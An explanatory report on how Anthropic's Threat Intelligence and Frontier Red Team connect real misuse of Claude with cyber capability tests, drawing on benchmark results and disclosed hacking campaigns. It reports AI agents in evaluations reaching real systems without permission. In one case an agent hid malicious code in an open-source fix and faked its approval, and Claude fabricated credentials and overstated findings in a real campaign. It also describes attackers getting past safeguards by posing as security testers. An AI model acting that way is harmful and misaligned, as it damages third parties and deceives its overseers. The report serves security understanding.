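# How Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team and Frontier Red Team connect real misuse with cyber capability tests

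## The two teams and what each can observe

Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models. Hackers can use such models to write malicious code, look for weak points in a network or sort through stolen files, and two Anthropic teams study this problem. The Frontier Red Team runs capability tests, mostly before a model's release. These are controlled trials of whether the model can do a given task. The Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse cases, in which someone has used Claude for harm, and reconstructs what happened from account activity and other intelligence.

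A tester chooses the model, the tools, the target and the number of attempts, and learns what the model can do under those conditions, regardless of who might later use it. An investigator controls none of these conditions and works backwards from what a user has already done with Claude to identify the methods and, if possible, the person. Test results and real misuse can differ because criminals may never find a use for an ability that a model shows on a hard test, and may do serious damage with abilities that testers had long considered ordinary.

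### The Threat Intelligence team

Anthropic's public page on the team, *Threat Intelligence*, lists detection as the first step of an investigation. Leads come from automated tools, the staff who enforce Anthropic's usage rules, intelligence partners and open sources. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), investigators compare signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with typical usage. They also check outside threat data against internal records and watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. Because some misuse looks harmful only in aggregate, the company also condenses individual interactions into summaries and analyses them together.

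Outside leads are important for finding misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote technology jobs under false pretences. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting and more through private sharing arrangements with other organisations.

Next, investigators work out what the actor did and how. They often organise this by the kill chain, the sequence of stages in a cyberattack from reconnaissance to theft or damage. In the same 2025 report, Anthropic split one data-extortion operation into five phases, from scanning for vulnerable systems to writing the ransom notes, and stated the AI's role in each. Among other things, the AI helped the attacker with lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network.

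The team next attributes the activity "where the evidence allows", in Anthropic's words, and then disrupts it by banning the accounts. A ban only cuts off access to Claude, so attackers keep whatever they have stolen and may well turn to another model.

In the next step, which bears most on the link between cases and tests, investigators turn their findings into improvements to the company's policies, product safeguards and classifiers. A classifier here is a version of Claude that monitors conversations for a particular kind of violation. After the extortion case, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of activity, added another detection method and shared technical indicators with partners. The last step on the team's list is sharing information with partners, governments and the public.

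The Threat Intelligence team belongs to Safeguards, the Anthropic organisation that detects, blocks and investigates harmful use of the models. Safeguards also employs policy, enforcement, data science and engineering staff, so investigators can pass their findings fairly directly to someone who can change a classifier. The team's remit extends beyond hacking. A job board has listed Threat Intelligence manager posts at Anthropic for fraud and model exploitation and for chemical, biological, nuclear and other advanced weapons. Anthropic has also advertised for a separate threat intelligence function in its Detection & Response team, whose job is to protect Anthropic itself from attackers.

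### The Frontier Red Team

The Frontier Red Team seems to date from 2023 or soon after. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* said that a staff member, a former UK government official, was launching a research team to speed up "frontier threats red teaming", the company's term at the time for probing models for national security risks. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) later described the work from inside the team. Staff begin with threat modelling, which means working out what would make a model dangerous in a given domain and what abilities it would need. They then design tests for those abilities, run them at scale and try to predict when models will gain the abilities they still lack. Heaton also described the team's part in the evaluations for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own commitments on what safeguards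 it needs as models become more capable.

In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the purpose Anthropic states most clearly for its tests is early warning. The company judged that its models showed early signs of rapid progress in cyber skills but did not yet substantially raise national security risk, and it wanted tests in place to detect when they did. It also argued that setting thresholds in advance let it develop AI faster, so the tests help it make release decisions as well as warn people outside the company.

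Much of the early evidence came from capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable system and proves success by recovering a hidden string, the flag. These challenges take few resources to run and are easy to score, and testers can reuse the same set on successive models.

Results also depend on scaffolding, the code and tools around a model that let it act over many steps. Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested Claude on simulated networks of about 50 machines, where it had to explore, break in and spread. Claude could not do this on its own. When the researchers added a purpose-built toolkit called Incalmo, it carried out an attack resembling a known large theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. The finding applies to the model and its tools together, so anyone who describes Claude's ability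 without mentioning the toolkit will overstate or understate it.

Neither of these exercises measures uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Measuring it requires a comparison like the one Anthropic reported for biology in the same March 2025 post. Some participants planned the acquisition of a bioweapon with Claude's help, others used only the internet, and the company compared their plans. The post's cyber results had no equivalent group working without the model. They showed that Claude was improving at hacking tasks, which is a reason to expect uplift but not a measurement of it.

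By 2026 the Frontier Red Team's mandate had widened from warning towards defence. On the team's page, *Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic describes the mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and "prototyping defenses against them". In a job advertisement from 15 July, *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* (2026), Anthropic announced a new cyber team that it was incubating inside the Frontier Red Team to build and deploy defences as well as study attacks. According to the advertisement, the Frontier Red Team also runs Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software vulnerabilities with Claude.

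### Has the Frontier Red Team moved?

In February 2025 Heaton placed the Frontier Red Team inside both the policy and the research organisations. On 11 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, a unit under co-founder Jack Clark that studies the effects of powerful AI on society. The company said the Institute was "bringing together and expanding" three research teams, including the Frontier Red Team. The Decoder, in *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, put the Institute's staff at around 30 people from the three groups.

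Other company pages fit less well with a clean transfer. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, an undated Anthropic job advertisement that sets out the team's plans for 2026, places the team within the company's Policy organisation. The team's own page lists it among Anthropic's research teams. Neither that page nor the July 2026 advertisement for a cyber lead mentions the Institute. The team has kept its name and its own head. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, identified Logan Graham as its leader in July 2026.

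Most likely, the Frontier Red Team joined the Institute in March 2026 and other pages use older or looser labels, though a later change of reporting line would also fit the evidence. The uncertainty matters less here because neither the 2025 description nor any of the 2026 ones puts the team in Safeguards, where the Threat Intelligence team works, and the announcement of the Institute did not place Threat Intelligence there.

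### What tests miss

In a capability test, the tester supplies the goal instead of a real attacker, so the result doesn't show whether anyone wants to carry out the attack, which victims they would pick or what they would do with the access. Anthropic acknowledged in March 2025 that real-world risk also depends on human expertise, specialised equipment and practical obstacles to carrying out a plan.

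The tests also leave out much of the defence a real attacker would face. A capture-the-flag challenge has a flaw planted by its designer, and usually no security staff are watching for the intruder. Anthropic acknowledged in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) that defensive work in practice is more complicated than its evaluations can capture. The team's recruitment material describes a project that addresses part of this gap by simulating AI defenders competing against AI attackers inside a network.

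These omissions tend to make a model look more dangerous than it would be in the field, but tests can also understate the danger, because the tester may set a lower budget than a real attacker would. On one benchmark, in which a model must reproduce known software flaws, Anthropic measured 28.9% success for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under a limit of $2 per flaw, and 66.7% when it removed the limit and allowed 30 tries. Thirty tries at one task cost about $45, which would not deter a serious criminal.

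Cyber evaluations are not always fully controlled. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had reached the internet during cyber evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. These incidents don't fit well as either misuse or controlled tests, because real organisations suffered intrusions but no user had set out to attack them.

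### What cases miss

The Threat Intelligence team can investigate only what it or someone else notices. It may never investigate a careful attacker who splits his work among many accounts, or whose requests look like ordinary security work. Anthropic gives this as a reason for having the team, since investigators look for patterns that existing detection systems might miss, but they can't count the misuse that goes unnoticed. Anthropic also publishes only some of its cases. Its August 2025 report offered "several recent examples", which can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse.

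The team can also observe directly only what happens on Claude. An attacker who uses a rival's model, or runs an openly available one on his own hardware, leaves no account activity for Anthropic to examine. Anthropic argued that its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models". That is plausible, since extortion and job fraud depend little on which chatbot the criminal uses, and partners share some intelligence about activity elsewhere, but the claim is still an extrapolation from one company's customers.

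People can misuse a model only once they have access to it, so misuse cases come too late to inform the first decision to release that model, and they provide little direct evidence about the next one. Users also encounter a model with its refusals and classifiers switched on, while testers can use one with weaker safeguards. In the 2025 biology trial, for example, Anthropic gave some participants a version that was less likely to refuse harmful requests. When a criminal fails at a task with Claude, the cause may be the model's limited ability or its safeguards, and each would lead to a different conclusion.

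Uplift is hard to measure from real misuse cases because an investigator can see what an attacker did with Claude but has to estimate what the attacker would have managed without it. When Anthropic writes that one person did the work of a team, it is relying on such an estimate. The estimate may be good, particularly where the attacker visibly lacks basic skills, but it is a different sort of evidence from a trial with a control group.

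### The public record of joint work

Each team's evidence could help fill the gaps in the other's. Investigators know which tasks attackers give Claude, and testers know what the next model will be able to do. It is less clear from what Anthropic has published how much of this knowledge the teams exchange.

The best public link between the two teams is Anthropic's October 2025 post on cyber defenders, filed under both Policy and Frontier Red Team. In it, Anthropic cited benchmark results and two cases from Safeguards (the extortion scheme and an espionage operation against telecommunications infrastructure) as evidence that AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached an inflection point. It also said it was already using the results of "our investigations and evaluations" to get better at catching misuse, for example by summarising activity across a whole organisation, which helps separate legitimate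 security work from attacks.

This is a direct statement that both kinds of evidence are used in detection. It does not identify the evaluations or the team that ran them, or show whether investigators' findings ever change what the Frontier Red Team tests. A shared place to publish is even weaker evidence of a connection between the teams. Anthropic describes the Frontier Red Team's blog as a place for that team's research and "occasionally" for work by other teams.

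Job advertisements describe daily work a little more closely. In its advertisement for Frontier Red Team cyber researchers, Anthropic lists Safeguards among the groups that senior recruits would work with, but does not name Threat Intelligence. In its *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* advertisement, Anthropic asks recruits to use their findings to systematically improve its safety approach and to work across teams to build up the threat intelligence programme, but does not mention the Frontier Red Team or capability tests.

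A third group, Cyber Harms policy, comes closest to connecting the two teams. Anthropic's *Technical Policy Manager, Cyber Harms* describes a manager who oversees cyber capability evaluations of new models, builds threat models, checks how safety systems perform on live traffic and partners with the Frontier Red Team. The group appears to belong to Safeguards, because Anthropic filed a related post, *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026), under that department. In another advertisement for cyber safeguards work, Anthropic asked for someone to "support AI uplift testing with operational insights on threat patterns", essentially to bring knowledge from real attacks into tests.

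The division of labour is less neat than the team names suggest. Safeguards runs its own capability tests, and Anthropic said in August 2025 that its pre-release checks included uplift testing for cyber harm, with government and industry partners. Lessons from misuse cases could therefore inform a test without involving the Frontier Red Team. None of these team pages and advertisements describes a standing procedure by which the Threat Intelligence team hands cases to the Frontier Red Team, or by which the Frontier Red Team's results direct an investigation. Anthropic may have an unpublished one.

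## Capability tests before release, and their use of real misuse

In its March 2025 post on the Frontier Red Team, Anthropic based its conclusions about cyber capabilities entirely on tests. The company called 2024 a "zero to one" moment. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of the challenges in Intercode CTF, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises for high school competitions, to solving nearly all of them. A model can do well on public challenges because they were in its training data, so Anthropic also tested Claude on new challenges it had written, and the results made the company confident that the improvement was real.

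Cybench is a harder public benchmark whose challenges come from capture-the-flag competitions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about a third of them within five attempts, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. Claude was improving at attacks on remote servers, web applications and cryptography. It still had trouble with exploring and breaking into a network, and with reverse engineering, which here means finding flaws in a compiled program without its source code.

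Claude's weakness at attacking networks probably matters more for judging risk, because a real intrusion takes many dependent steps. On the simulated networks, Claude and other language models succeeded only with the Incalmo toolkit. The toolkit handled some of the planning, so simple instructions were enough, and Anthropic expected later models to need less of that help. The models' failure without the toolkit was therefore fairly weak reassurance, since an attacker who could write a similar one might already have been able to overcome this weakness.

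Anthropic judged that its models did not yet substantially raise national security risk. It did not name a cyber test score or task that would indicate a substantial increase, and it cited no observed misuse for or against that judgment.

### The "inflection point" argument

By October 2025 Anthropic had become more worried. In its post on cyber defenders, it supported the "inflection point" claim with benchmarks, outside work and the two Safeguards cases.

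The main outside evidence was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams used language models, including Claude, to build systems that searched millions of lines of code for vulnerabilities. The organisers had planted some flaws, but the teams also found real ones that nobody had known about, and sometimes patched them. This is some evidence that models are good at more than artificial puzzles.

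The extortion and espionage cases show that attackers found Claude useful in practice, but they don't confirm the new scores. Anthropic had reported the extortion case in August, before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that earned those scores. That case suggests that serious harm can start well before a model reaches impressive scores.

The post was also partly a product announcement and included endorsements from two security companies. Anthropic had assigned researchers to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers, such as training in advanced exploitation or malware writing. Earlier models had become better at hacking as a by-product of general progress. Sonnet 4.5's improvement came from both general progress and this deliberate effort, so it is a poor basis for predicting the next model's cyber skills.

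### What Cybench and CyberGym measured

One Cybench challenge required Claude to analyse network traffic, extract malware from it, then decompile and decrypt the malware. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need at least an hour, and Claude took 38 minutes. Across the benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to solve a challenge in one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1, a model only two months older, was in ten attempts.

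CyberGym tests models on real open-source software. In one part, the model gets a general description of a known weakness and has to find and reproduce it. In the other, it looks for vulnerabilities that nobody has reported. On the known flaws, Sonnet 4.5's success rate more than doubled when Anthropic lifted the $2 spending limit and allowed 30 trials. Because both changed at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. But each trial cost only about $1.50, which is below the original limit, so most of the gain probably came from the repeated attempts.

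Repetition helps because an attacker needs only one success. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, thirty attempts would produce at least one success about 79% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 found new vulnerabilities in 5% of CyberGym's projects with one trial and in over 33% with thirty. The increase was smaller than independent attempts would produce, presumably because vulnerabilities are easy for the model to find in some projects and very hard in others, even with many trials. A third of the projects would still give many targets to an attacker who doesn't care which one he hits.

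Claude was worse at repairing flaws. When Anthropic asked it to patch CyberGym vulnerabilities, only 15% of the patches matched the human-written fix in substance. Claude graded the patches itself. A valid fix that differed from the human one counted as a failure, so 15% may well understate its success rate.

Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* gives a more cautious assessment of the same model. Irregular, a security testing firm that worked with Anthropic, used private challenges in exploitation, network attack and evading detection that were much harder than the public ones. Sonnet 4.5 beat earlier models in nearly every category but failed most of the hard challenges. Sometimes it listed several ways forward, some of them correct, and never tried any. The firm concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. These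 findings are compatible with an inflection point, which is a claim about direction, but they fall far short of showing that Sonnet 4.5 had made hacking easy.

### Did Claude's cyber skills double in six months?

In the October post, Anthropic wrote that it had doubled Claude's Cybench success rate "in just the past six months". It was comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with ten attempts at each challenge. The two models were released about seven months apart, and the size of the change depends on how one measures it.

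| Measure (ten attempts) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35.9% | 76.5% | 2.1 times as high |
| Failure rate | 64.1% | 23.5% | 63% lower |
| Odds of success | 0.56 to 1 | 3.26 to 1 | 5.8 times as high |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are useful because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If a model scores 76.5%, even a perfect score would be only 1.3 times higher. Judged by the success rate alone, progress would seem to have slowed sharply, when scores were only nearing the benchmark's maximum.

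Cybench is also small. Anthropic used 37 of its 40 challenges, leaving out three that were difficult to implement, so each one counts for 2.7 percentage points. The gain of about 41 points is roughly 15 more challenges solved, too many to be due to luck. But the size of the gain depends on how hard those 37 challenges are. A set with more easy challenges would have given a smaller ratio, and a set with more hard ones might have given a much larger one.

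The doubling is accurate, after rounding, for one score on one benchmark, but it does not show that Claude's cyber capabilities doubled overall. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for attacks on whole networks, and on CyberGym the rate of finding new vulnerabilities in a single trial rose from about 2% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 5% for Sonnet 4.5. There is also no reason to think that a criminal using the newer model would do twice as much damage.

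### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Cybench became too easy to measure further gains in capability. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge it attempted, each on the first try. It was the first model in the Mythos class, Anthropic's most capable tier in 2026.

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general release. According to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026), the company said the model was good enough at finding and exploiting serious software flaws to justify limiting access to selected defenders. They received it through Project Glasswing, which gave them a chance to find and fix weaknesses while Anthropic studied the model's capabilities and worked on safeguards. This is the clearest case of Anthropic using cyber tests to decide who could use a Claude model, and it acted on what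 the model might allow without waiting for anyone to misuse it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first generally available Mythos-class model, on 9 June 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had initially considered the model too dangerous to release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the restricted version, but automatically hands certain cyber requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic product head told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, even though this diverted some legitimate security work.

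Under this arrangement, testers still measure what the model can do without safeguards, but the decision to release it publicly now depends on whether an attacker can get past those safeguards. In the system card for the two models, which reports test results at release, Anthropic judged that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

Anthropic used the same structure for its next pair of models. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, which largely test the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic loosened one restriction by letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level.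 It kept a wide safety margin elsewhere, accepting that its classifiers would block some harmless work. It had found no critical-severity jailbreak (a method of getting round the safeguards).

That reasoning does not visibly draw on observed misuse. The card's chapter on cyber has headings for mitigations, capability evaluations, safeguard coverage and attempts to break the safeguards, but none for real attacks. The cyber conclusions in the card's summary all come from tests. This is partly because misuse of a new model comes after its release. Even the later cyber cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) all involved models below the Mythos class. But misuse of earlier models could still have guided the choice of tests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of attackers' techniques, had appeared on the Frontier Red Team's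 own site three months before the card.

### When tests reached real targets

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested Claude models since at least Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it and its US counterpart examined before release. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of Anthropic's latest general assessment of catastrophic risk, describes the institute's more alarming results for Mythos 5 in July 2026. The institute removed the model's normal safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. It ran one challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten of those runs a model took unprompted action against real targets. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 separate actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

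In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project after a keyword search led it to the wrong one. It registered accounts through the anonymising network Tor and submitted a genuine bug fix with the malicious code hidden inside. Then it used another account to fake approval for the change. The commentary does not break down the 122 runs by model, so readers can't calculate a failure rate for Mythos 5 from them.

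The three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 also came from tests. Those tests were misconfigured, so the intrusions are evidence of actual harm as well as capability.

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". In the September card Anthropic said it did so because it was less certain after the disclosures about model behaviour in cyber evaluations. The commentator at ai.rud.is gives the UK institute's test as the main cause, and adds that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts and thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". The company seems to have raised the rating as a precaution.

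### Cyber in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Cyber tests changed the rating for misalignment, an odd result that stems from how Anthropic organises its risk policy. The same commentator observed that offensive cyber has no threshold, rating or formal threat model of its own in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, has no row for cyberattacks by users. Its four rows cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Neither the policy's list of revisions since 2023 nor the version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a cyber threshold.

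Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months under the policy, and they follow the same categories. The February *Risk Report* (2026) has a section for each of the four. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists three threat models for the August edition, with chemical and biological weapons counted as one, and cyber is again absent.

In the February report, Anthropic said it looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood and in which AI has a clear role. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless AI seems likely to change that, and puts more emphasis on prevention where early warning would be hard to get. It did not apply these criteria to cyber in that passage. It probably considers hacking common but rarely catastrophic, and expects to see smaller attacks before a disaster. TheZvi (2026),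 in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understood the argument that cyber is not catastrophic enough on its own, but still found the omission odd and thought that Anthropic needed to deal with the risk in practice. The case for waiting for warning signs is also weaker when a new model is much more capable than the one attackers have been using.

Anthropic may well have a formal cyber threshold even though this policy doesn't include one. It has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its duties under Californian and European law. The September card also mentions a "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, which is missing from the policy's table too, so Anthropic evidently has some thresholds outside the policy.

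The omission of cyber affects how much Anthropic has to explain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which introduced the Risk Reports, requires the company to set out the evidence on each listed threat, describe its safeguards and assess the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The policy does not require the same process for cyber. Anthropic used its discretion when it held back Mythos Preview, and the current version of the policy explicitly allows the company to refuse to deploy a model in circumstances the policy does not cover. It could presumably relax such a restriction just as freely. The policy includes no score that outsiders could use to check either decision, and no number or severity of misuse cases that would oblige Anthropic to reconsider.

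Cyber tests still affect other protections. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic uses cyber, coding and biology evaluations to judge whether a rival has successfully copied Claude's abilities by training a model on Claude's outputs.

Misuse cases have a smaller formal role. In the February report, Anthropic listed Threat Intelligence's monitoring of cyberattacks among the research that falls outside its priority threats. The policy does include threat intelligence among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, but there the task is to watch for jailbreaks. For cyber, the clearest link in the August report concerns data retention. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers whose agreements now provide for no retention. One reason is that it has seen attackers use stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who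 owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. This change, prompted partly by real cases, should help investigators detect misuse of models that have already been released.

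## Case reports of misuse, and their use of capability tests

Anthropic published major hacking cases in August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026. It tied a case directly to its capability tests only in November 2025.

### August 2025: extortion with human direction

Anthropic tracks the criminal in the August extortion case as GTG-2002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for an actor that abuses AI. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run commands. According to Anthropic, Claude helped decide which data to steal and used victims' financial records to set ransoms, which sometimes exceeded $500,000.

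A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not spread through a simulated network without the Incalmo toolkit. The two findings are compatible because the tests measured what Claude could do alone, whereas this criminal was directing it. Claude also had a standing file of the criminal's preferred methods, and newer models may have helped too. Tests of what a model can do alone are therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do when a person directs it.

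In another August case, a Chinese actor used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets and appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers. Anthropic found Claude involved in 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This count measures the breadth of Claude's involvement but not how well it did the work, because giving advice or drafting a script could be enough for a tactic to count.

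The best evidence of uplift came from a UK-based seller of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The seller apparently could not write the encryption without Claude, yet sold working packages for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic cited no capability test in any of these cases.

### November 2025: was the campaign a successful forecast?

In November 2025, Anthropic published an announcement and a 13-page report, both titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. They describe GTG-1002, which Anthropic judged with high confidence to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

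Anthropic opened the announcement with its evaluation results, recalling its "inflection point" argument and citing a doubling of cyber capabilities in six months, a figure that holds for one benchmark score. It then presented the campaign as confirming its prediction that these capabilities would keep developing, and wrote that what stood out was how quickly they had done so "at scale".

The order of events weakens the claim that the forecast was successful. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, so it already knew about the attack when it published the inflection-point argument in October. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the doubled score, came out at the end of September, so the first attacks Anthropic detected must have used earlier models. The prediction also included no number or date, so almost any serious new case would have fitted it.

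The surprise about scale is more informative, because the benchmarks measured how often Claude solved a given challenge, not how many organisations an attacker could work on at once. GTG-1002 ran several intrusions in parallel, and at the peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day. In December 2025, Logan Graham, the head of the Frontier Red Team, testified about the campaign at a House Homeland Security hearing.

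### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In the full report, Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of activity and the number and patterns of requests, but did not define a unit of work.

Claude's share of the work depends on the unit used to measure it. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Claude would account for between 86% and 99% of the time, but a far smaller share of the decisions on whether to go ahead, because people chose the targets, approved the move to active exploitation and decided what to steal.

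The estimate is consistent with the earlier finding that models needed a purpose-built toolkit, because GTG-1002 had built its own counterpart to Incalmo. Its framework split the attack into small tasks, tracked progress, moved the operation from stage to stage and connected Claude to mostly open-source hacking tools. The campaign showed that a well-resourced attacker would make the effort to build such a framework and could make it work on real targets. The 80 to 90% estimate presumably excludes the work of building the framework.

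AI can also do a large share of the work in an attack without giving the attackers uplift. An ordinary password-guessing program makes nearly all the guesses in an attack, and attackers had such programs long before language models. Anthropic did not estimate how many organisations the group could have attacked without AI.

TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT to breach government agencies* covers a different campaign, studied by security researchers at Gambit, an outside firm. They found that one attacker targeted nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, and that Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the remote command execution. This figure is easier to interpret than the estimate for GTG-1002 because it is a share of one kind of action. It can't confirm that estimate, but it makes a figure of that size less surprising. The attacker also relied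 on custom tools, including a 17,550-line program that sent stolen server data to an OpenAI model for analysis.

### Why invented credentials matter

In its announcement of the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic wrote that Claude "occasionally" invented credentials or presented public information as secret. The full report is harsher, stating that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally fabricated data.

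A capture-the-flag challenge catches this kind of error automatically, because an invented flag won't match the real one, and a wrong answer usually does little harm. On a real network, where there is no flag to check against, trying a false password wastes time, and repeated failed logins may alert the defenders. Mistaking a public document for a secret one can be worse, because only someone who knows what was already public will notice the error. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to validate all of Claude's claimed results and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

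Attackers can automate some of the checking. GTG-1002's framework could already confirm that an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) had run on the target, which serves much the same purpose as a flag. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two other groups that built checks into their workflows. GTG-50020 re-tested its agents' findings to see whether they gave working access, and GTG-10007 tried its exploits on lab copies of the products. Judging the value of stolen information is probably harder to automate.

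### The case against the November report

Anthropic named no victims and published no malware samples, network addresses or other traces that defenders could look for in their own systems. So outsiders have to take the report's attribution to China, number of breaches and 80 to 90% estimate on trust.

The attack's novelty is also debatable. The attackers used standard tools, hackers have automated scanning and password attacks for decades, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among about 30 targets. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story. A Claude that can do a hacking team's work sounds like a powerful product, and the company advised security teams to use AI for defence.

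Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners. Some outsiders may therefore have been able to check parts of the account, but the public could not. Anthropic conceded that much of the method was not new, writing that the group's custom work went into integrating existing tools. It argued that this would make the method easier for others to copy.

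Later evidence supports that argument. In 2026 Anthropic found criminals and lone activists operating in the same way as state groups. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, a Russian-language summary of research by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes four campaigns between May and August 2026 in which attackers used Claude Code. One attacker in Indonesia had limited skills and sometimes had to prompt the model manually to continue, but still compromised several government domains. A Russian-speaking group could start a seven-stage attack with a single command. An outside firm has therefore seen operations of the same kind as GTG-1002, though none of this verifies the details of that case.

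Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to be cautious about its emphasis, such as the announcement's milder wording about Claude's errors. It is a weaker reason to think the company made the case up, because Anthropic was disclosing that its own product had helped spies break into government agencies, and that the spies had got past its safeguards by posing as security testers. Anthropic said it releases such models because defenders need the same abilities, and added that its Threat Intelligence team had used Claude heavily in the investigation.

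Anthropic's commercial stake was even more visible by September 2026, when it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn (WHDH, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). But it also published more evidence. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) wrote that security experts had largely applauded the September report, which included technical indicators that defenders could use, but noted that Anthropic gave no broader figures on how much misuse it was detecting.

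### September 2026: exploits or the whole kill chain?

Anthropic cited no capability test in the September report's chapter on hacking. It did address capability in biology, writing that older models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it could no longer give that assurance for current models. A similar statement about hacking would have let readers compare the cases with the tests.

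Anthropic wrote that the risk is "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain" than in AI developing exploits at scale, which many commentators focus on. Developing exploits is one stage of that chain, so the claim, taken literally, compares a part with the whole. The more useful version is that AI currently helps attackers more in the other stages, such as finding targets, moving through networks and sorting stolen data.

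Most of the September cases fit that version. The attackers relied largely on stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing. One operator linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, searched 1.8 million Android apps for exposed credentials. In another ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it.

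Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that a Chinese-linked group used AI agents and familiar techniques to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside only nine of them. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, which supports Anthropic's view that its own cases reflect wider patterns. In a separate campaign investigated by the security firm Kaspersky, people broke in by hand and then installed an AI-directed agent. Compromising the accounts that controlled the network then took three to four days.

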